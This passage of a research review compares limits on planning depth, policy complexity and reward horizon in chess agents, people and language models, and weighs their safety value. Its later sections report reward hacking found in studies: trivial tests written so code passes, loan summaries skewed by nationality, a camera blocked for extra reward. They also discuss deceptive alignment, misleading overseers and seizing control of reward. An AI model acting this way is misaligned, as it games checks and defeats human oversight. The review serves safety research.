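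Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer found the winning move but the full network chose another one. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, with future moves of the winning line affecting the network's calculations much as in puzzles it solved. But the later layers increasingly shifted the choice toward safe moves, and 87 percent of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activity to counter this shift, it solved 71.7 percent of them.

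A network can therefore plan more than its playing strength indicates. If limiting search led to more look-ahead inside the network, a test that measured only its moves could miss some of the increase.

Designers can also train a network to look ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess policy that learns to predict both players' coming moves and uses those predictions to choose its next move, without a separate search algorithm. Because the designers moved the planning into the network themselves, this experiment doesn't show what an agent does when they only limit it.

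### People under time pressure

Psychologists can limit people's planning by giving them less time. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (2016), Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues randomly divided 30 students into two groups of 15 and gave one group 2 seconds for each choice and the other 0.7 seconds.

In each round, a participant made two choices in a row, which led to one of four final states. Each choice led to its usual result 70 percent of the time and to a rare one otherwise. Only one final state held a reward, which moved about every five rounds.

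After a participant finds the reward, whether they should repeat their first choice depends on how far ahead they plan. Someone who plans both steps aims for the final state that held the reward. Someone who plans one step and then relies on habit aims for the middle state that came before it. Someone who relies on habit alone repeats the choices that worked.

| Results of the last round's two choices | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then habit | Habit alone |
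|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| Usual, rare | switch | repeat | repeat |
| Rare, usual | switch | switch | repeat |
| Rare, rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

Both groups' first choices fitted a mixture of planning both steps and planning one step followed by habit. The group with less time relied less on the first strategy and more on the second. Habit alone wasn't needed to explain either group's first choices. At the second choice, where only one step remained to plan, habit had an average weight of 0.59 in the group with less time and 0.37 in the other.

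This experiment meets more of the standard than most because the researchers assigned the limit at random and looked for changes in both planning and habit. However, the weights in their statistical model have to add up to 1, so less weight on planning means more weight on the other strategies. The repeat-or-switch patterns don't have this problem, but their results are mixed. The sign of planning one step and then using habit was stronger under time pressure after rewarded rounds (p = 0.034) but not after unrewarded ones (p = 0.9).

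Participants with less time also played 500 rounds, while the others played 350, so the first group had more practice in which to form habits. And Keramati and colleagues didn't match the groups by points earned. The evidence that time pressure makes planning shallower is therefore stronger than the evidence that people compensate by using habit more in absolute terms.

### Language models that answer without writing

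A language model that trains with a penalty on reasoning tokens might respond by doing more of the reasoning inside its network.

To find out whether a penalty on length teaches a model to do more reasoning internally, one can make it answer new problems immediately, before and after training with the penalty. Suppose it solves 80 percent of problems with written reasoning both times, but its answers get much shorter. If it solves 30 percent without written reasoning before training and 45 percent afterwards, it has probably learned to do more reasoning internally. If it solves 30 percent both times, the tokens it dropped were probably unnecessary.

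Other possible measurements come from *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which estimates how far ahead a model plans before it produces its next token, and whether it also represents alternatives to the answer it gives. The method summarises the model's internal states as discrete codes and measures the mutual information between these codes, so the results don't depend on what a probe has learned. How strongly a model represented alternatives depended on the task's difficulty and the model's quality.

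*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looks for features that causally affect a word the model is planning to use. It revisits a case where earlier work used probes to predict which animal a model would mention in its next sentence. The researchers replaced the model's internal activity at the end of one prompt with its activity from another prompt that had led to a different animal. If that activity contained a plan, the model should then have mentioned the second animal. The results didn't meet their causal condition for planning, and they consider planning unlikely in this case.

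These papers measure how models prepare upcoming words. They don't measure how hard a problem a model can solve without written reasoning, or whether that changes after someone limits what it writes.

### Combinations that remain untested

Several limits and measurements already exist separately, but nobody seems to have combined them.

| Limit | Measurement still missing | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
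| Price on policy information | Planning depth and world-model size | Wu and Sims measured complexity and reward in agents without a planner |
| Cap on search depth | Implicit planning in the policy network | Hamrick and colleagues measured how well the network played without search |
| Coarser world model | Policy complexity and planning depth | Langer and Ay measured the use of a two-unit controller |
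| Fewer network runs per move | Pauses, and planning carried over between moves | Bush and colleagues found planning in agents without repeated runs |
| Price on reasoning tokens | Accuracy without written reasoning | Liu and colleagues measured answer length and accuracy |

The experiment on search depth may be the easiest to complete, because MuZero can learn Sokoban with a shallow search and the Sokoban probes can be used to look for plans. One could train networks with searches of different depths, select versions with equal solve rates, and check whether those trained with shallower searches represent longer or more accurate plans internally. They may not, because a deeper search also gives the network better plans to imitate.

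Experiments that limit two parts at once are missing too. If agents compensate for a shallow search with implicit planning, an experiment could also reduce how many times the network runs before each move and test whether the agent pauses more, learns a larger set of stored responses, or simply solves fewer levels.

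## What these limits do and do not offer for safety

Some researchers hope that limits on planning or complexity could make capable agents safer, by making their plans easier for people to check or by leaving less room for strategies their designers didn't intend. How well this works depends on which part of the agent the limit affects.

### The case for a shallow planner

One argument for having an agent simulate its plans explicitly, instead of relying on a value function, is that people can inspect the simulation. A search tree shows the moves the agent considered and what it expected to follow from each, while a value function outputs only a number.

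A value function can also assign value to things that were useful only as a means to reward. Suppose an agent has learned in many games that picking up keys leads to reward, because keys open doors with treasure behind them. Its value function may then rate keys highly even in a game without doors. Simulating that game with a correct world model would show that the keys are useless.

A designer can also reduce the search depth. The main worry is deceptive alignment, where an agent behaves well during training only because that will help it pursue a different goal later. Such an agent has to connect its current behavior to an opportunity that may be thousands of steps away. The argument for limiting depth is that an agent that can't plan more than a dozen steps ahead can't make that connection.

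Limiting planning depth can undermine the goal of keeping plans open to inspection. Search and a value function are often substitutes, so the limit can move planning from the search tree into the value function, which is harder for people to inspect.

The value function can also contain a long-range strategy that the agent never simulates. Suppose an agent discovers by trial and error that blocking a camera leads to extra reward twenty moves later. Its value function will assign high values to states with a blocked camera, and a planner that looks only one move ahead will choose moves that lead to them. The designer would have to remove the value function or train it only on near-term rewards, as well as limiting planning depth, to rule out such strategies.

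Even the search tree may be hard to read. MuZero's world model doesn't predict what the agent will see, so a person can follow the moves in the tree but may not be able to tell what situations they lead to.

### Planning outside the planner

A cap on the explicit planner doesn't stop the rest of the network from planning, as the Sokoban agent in the previous section showed. Similarly, training a language model only to predict the next token gives it, in a sense, a horizon of one token, but may not stop it from planning ahead. Planning helps the model choose correctly between "a" and "an", for example, because the choice depends on the word that follows.

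For safety, it matters whether a network looks ahead to improve its current output or gives up reward now to get more later. One could test a language model for the second behavior by inserting long runs of a made-up word at random points in its training text. Within a run, the next word is easy to predict. A model that sacrificed accuracy now for easier predictions later would predict the made-up word more often than it occurs.

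Ordinary training does not reward a language model for making a worse prediction now to get better ones later, because the training text is fixed and the model's predictions don't change what comes next. A reinforcement learning agent's outputs do affect what it encounters next, so it could gain more reward later by accepting less now. A language model can still learn to imitate far-sighted behaviour from its data, for example by learning to predict the moves of a chess program that searches ahead.

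The claim that a depth cap prevents deceptive alignment still rests on argument, not on experiments.

### Are simple policies safer?

A simple policy may be easier to predict, but it can still be harmful. For example, the policy "always press delete" has a policy complexity of zero and a very short description.

Penalizing complexity can encourage reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designers didn't want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. The reward included a penalty of 0.002 per character of code. One agent, asked for a program that sorts a list, wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command shortened the code by eight characters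 and so raised the reward by 0.016. The researchers suspect that the length penalty strengthened this behaviour.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy that people trust, rather than for complexity in general. Developers of language models often do this during reinforcement learning. The reference is usually the model before this training, when it had mainly learned to predict human text. Designers hope this will keep the agent from doing anything that people would be very unlikely to do.

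But the reference policy only approximates the people it imitates. If they never press a certain button but the reference gives pressing it a probability of 1 percent, their behaviour diverges from the reference by only 0.014 bits. An agent that presses the button 1 percent of the time has zero divergence from the reference but infinite divergence from the people.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that this gap can be large enough for an agent to collect nearly the maximum reward. They consider this dangerous because designers can rarely specify exactly what they want. If the reward is even slightly wrong, a policy that maximises it may involve taking control of the reward itself.

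#### The theorem

The reference policy in the theorem is an ideal predictor based on observations of how trusted people act. It gives every program that could explain their behaviour a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, then rules out programs that contradict the observations.

Suppose something happens for the first time. For every program that explains the people's behaviour so far, there is a variant that acts identically until this event and then switches to maximising reward. Past observations can't rule out the variant, and it is only slightly longer, since "search for actions that lead to high reward" is a short instruction. If the switch adds 40 bits, the variant has at least 2⁻⁴⁰ of the original program's weight.

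The agent can adopt the reward-maximising policy after the event, and its total divergence from the reference will be at most about 40 bits. In general, the limit in bits is

K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward the agent maximises, E is the new event, v is the level of reward the agent aims to exceed, ξ is the probability that the reference gave to everything so far, and d is a small constant. The agent can aim for any v below the best achievable value, as judged by the predictor's own beliefs about the world. Choosing v so that vξ is a simple number keeps that term small.

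The agent uses these bits only once, however long it continues. Over a million actions, 40 bits average 0.00004 bits per action. If the penalty is 0.1 per bit, the switch reduces the agent's total reward by 4. If the new policy earns 0.01 more per action, the agent gains 10,000.

More data barely helps, because it raises K(E) very slowly. The events that are still new to the predictor become more complicated to describe as its data grows, but Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

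Using another measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. A finite limit on divergence rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability, but a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability the agent moves between outcomes, could still allow it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself.

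#### The experiment

To test whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language-model agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral, an open model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent's reward depended on how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's total divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). They used a cap because they couldn't find a suitable penalty per token. A low penalty no longer restrained agents once they found a high-reward strategy, and a high one kept them from learning.

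The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a silent conversation earns this reward many times. Most of the divergence came in the first few responses, which established a pattern of silence that Mixtral itself was likely to continue. In longer episodes with the same limit on total divergence, the agents were silent at least as often. This suggests developers should watch the total divergence and not just the average per token.

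GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it favoured the policy named first.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A looser limit made the agents' behaviour both simpler and worse. If the reference gives a pattern a 1 in 22,000 chance, making that pattern certain takes a divergence of about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would answer their students with repeated silence, so the agents were probably further from people than from Mixtral.

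This supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that its reference hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't test whether policies close to the maximum reward are usually simple. Silence is a simple behaviour in any task and happened to earn a high reward here. The evidence also comes from a few training runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

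#### A more cautious reference

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it. Suppose there are two actions, and three plausible models give the first 20, 10 and 0 percent. The reference gives it zero, so an agent with a finite limit on divergence from the reference can't take it. The models give the second action 80, 90 and 100 percent, so the reference gives it 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent is the chance that the reference asks a person for help.

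If a correct model of the people is among the plausible ones, limiting divergence from this reference is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the people. The chance of asking for help also falls towards zero over time. But computing this reference exactly is impossible in practice, and Cohen and colleagues had no way to test it. The limit could also stop an agent from finding useful strategies that people would never try.

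#### Evidence from other language models

The peer-reviewed version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim that every leading language model is trained with a penalty for departing from a predictive reference. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent developers leave the penalty out.

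The penalty can still be useful. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), agents trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty than without it, though it also excluded some good policies. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a small language model trained on programming problems. A higher penalty suppressed reward hacking, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its level before training, so the penalty seems to have worked largely by preventing the model from learning much.

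The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argues that the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and hardly restrains long-term plans. A comment on another post, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, suggests that strange behaviour with a low divergence might still look strange in a summary. Neither the post nor the comment gives experimental evidence.

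### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

A designer can also limit which consequences count towards the agent's reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises only the reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. The agent can't affect the outside world before then, and afterwards it can't gain any more reward for that episode. Gaining power outside the room therefore wouldn't increase the reward it maximises, however far ahead it can plan.

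The agent could still learn a wrong model of where its reward comes from, such as one in which the reward depends on what the operator tells a colleague the next day. This model might fit all past episodes, but it would give the agent a reason to influence outside events. To prevent this, the agent favours world models that use less memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume that a harmful model that makes accurate predictions always needs more memory than a correct one, because it has to represent more of the world.

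Under this assumption, a strong enough memory penalty provably makes the agent very likely to eventually settle on harmless models. The agent also learns from a human mentor who sometimes takes over, and in the long run it earns at least about as much reward as the mentor. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment, which indirectly supports the assumption.

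Like the ideal predictor, this agent would take far too much computation to build. The proof also covers only its eventual behaviour, so the claim that it would be safe while learning rests on informal argument. The agent can still plan within the episode, and might give the operator a convincing but wrong answer or threaten to cause harm outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter consider such threats less dangerous because the operator could leave and do nothing.

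### Rewarding one step at a time

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) shortens the training objective to a single step. For each action, an overseer estimates how much it will help with the rest of the task. The agent then maximises

immediate reward + approval

without adding any later rewards. It can still learn the early steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer sees why they are useful.

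Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a high reward that none would earn alone. They prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, the training objective gives it no incentive to control later states or rewards. But the agent does have an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by misleading the overseer.

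Unlike planner overfitting, reward hacking can happen even with a perfect world model, because the reward itself is wrong.

#### Three test environments

Ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking in all three environments where Farquhar and colleagues compared it with MONA. Two of the environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and have two steps each. In the programming task, ordinary agents learned to write trivial tests. MONA agents earned less of the measured reward, but their code did better on tests the researchers had held back. Both kinds of agent received the same feedback at each step, and ten training runs of each showed the pattern.

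In the other language-model task, the agent summarises a loan application, then uses only the summary to decide on it. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the researchers' constructed data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. Ordinary agents exceeded this by describing the same finances more favourably for one nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, these agents' rewards fell sharply, while those of MONA agents did not.

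The monitor's penalty may not explain why the agents hid the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agents still hid it. The researchers suggest that the language model already tended not to mention nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. Agents with a long optimisation horizon learned to do this, but MONA agents did not. When the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, MONA training made it unlearn this strategy and push in one box as intended.

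The MONA experiments included a fourth environment, in which two agents bid in auctions. Ordinary training didn't produce the expected stable collusion, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

#### The source of approval

The overseer has to judge actions without seeing their outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of a model make a decision from the agent's summary, then basing approval on that decision. The agent learned to influence the decision through the tone of the summary, so reward hacking returned.

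The overseer's approval also determines how useful the agent is. If the overseer could perfectly predict the value of each action, MONA would find the best policy. With a less capable overseer, MONA may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, such as a surprising but brilliant move in Go. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought monitoring those systems was enough.

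*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve. In the original study's released data, ordinary agents hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time, and MONA agents did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent never hacked the reward but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

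This result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to hack the reward. One part of the overseer also learned to recognise the hack, whereas MONA is meant to work even when the overseer can't.

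#### Slightly longer horizons

A designer can relax MONA by including only the rewards from the next few steps. Later rewards can still indirectly affect the agent's current choice, because they influence how it will act during those steps.

A short horizon can't guarantee that an agent avoids reward hacking, because the agent may take the first step of a hack if that step is rewarding in itself. A longer horizon also doesn't always increase the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91.

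### Limiting rewards and limiting computation

A depth cap limits what an agent can compute when it acts, while MONA limits which consequences the training objective rewards. The difference matters in the camera task.

| Agent | Trained on all rewards in the episode | Trained on immediate reward and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one move ahead and uses a value function | Can learn to block the camera | Has no incentive to block it for later reward |
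| Can predict the whole episode | Can find the same strategy by planning | Can foresee the extra reward, but has no incentive to pursue it |

A limit on rewards doesn't remove the ability to plan. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" from earlier training might pursue a reward hack that MONA doesn't encourage. A strict limit on computation could prevent that, but it would have to cover the whole network and would make the agent worse at legitimate tasks that need long plans.

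The language-model experiments test a limit on rewards alone, since both kinds of agent used the same model and differed only in which rewards affected each step. The main Camera Dropbox experiment changes the limits on rewards and planning depth together, because its agents planned by value iteration and shortening the horizon also reduced how many steps they could look ahead.

A further experiment in Camera Dropbox could separate the two. Researchers could cap the search at one move, give the agent a value function trained on all the rewards in an episode, and see whether it still learns to block the camera. If it does, the cap would have reduced planning depth without preventing the behaviour the designer wanted to avoid.
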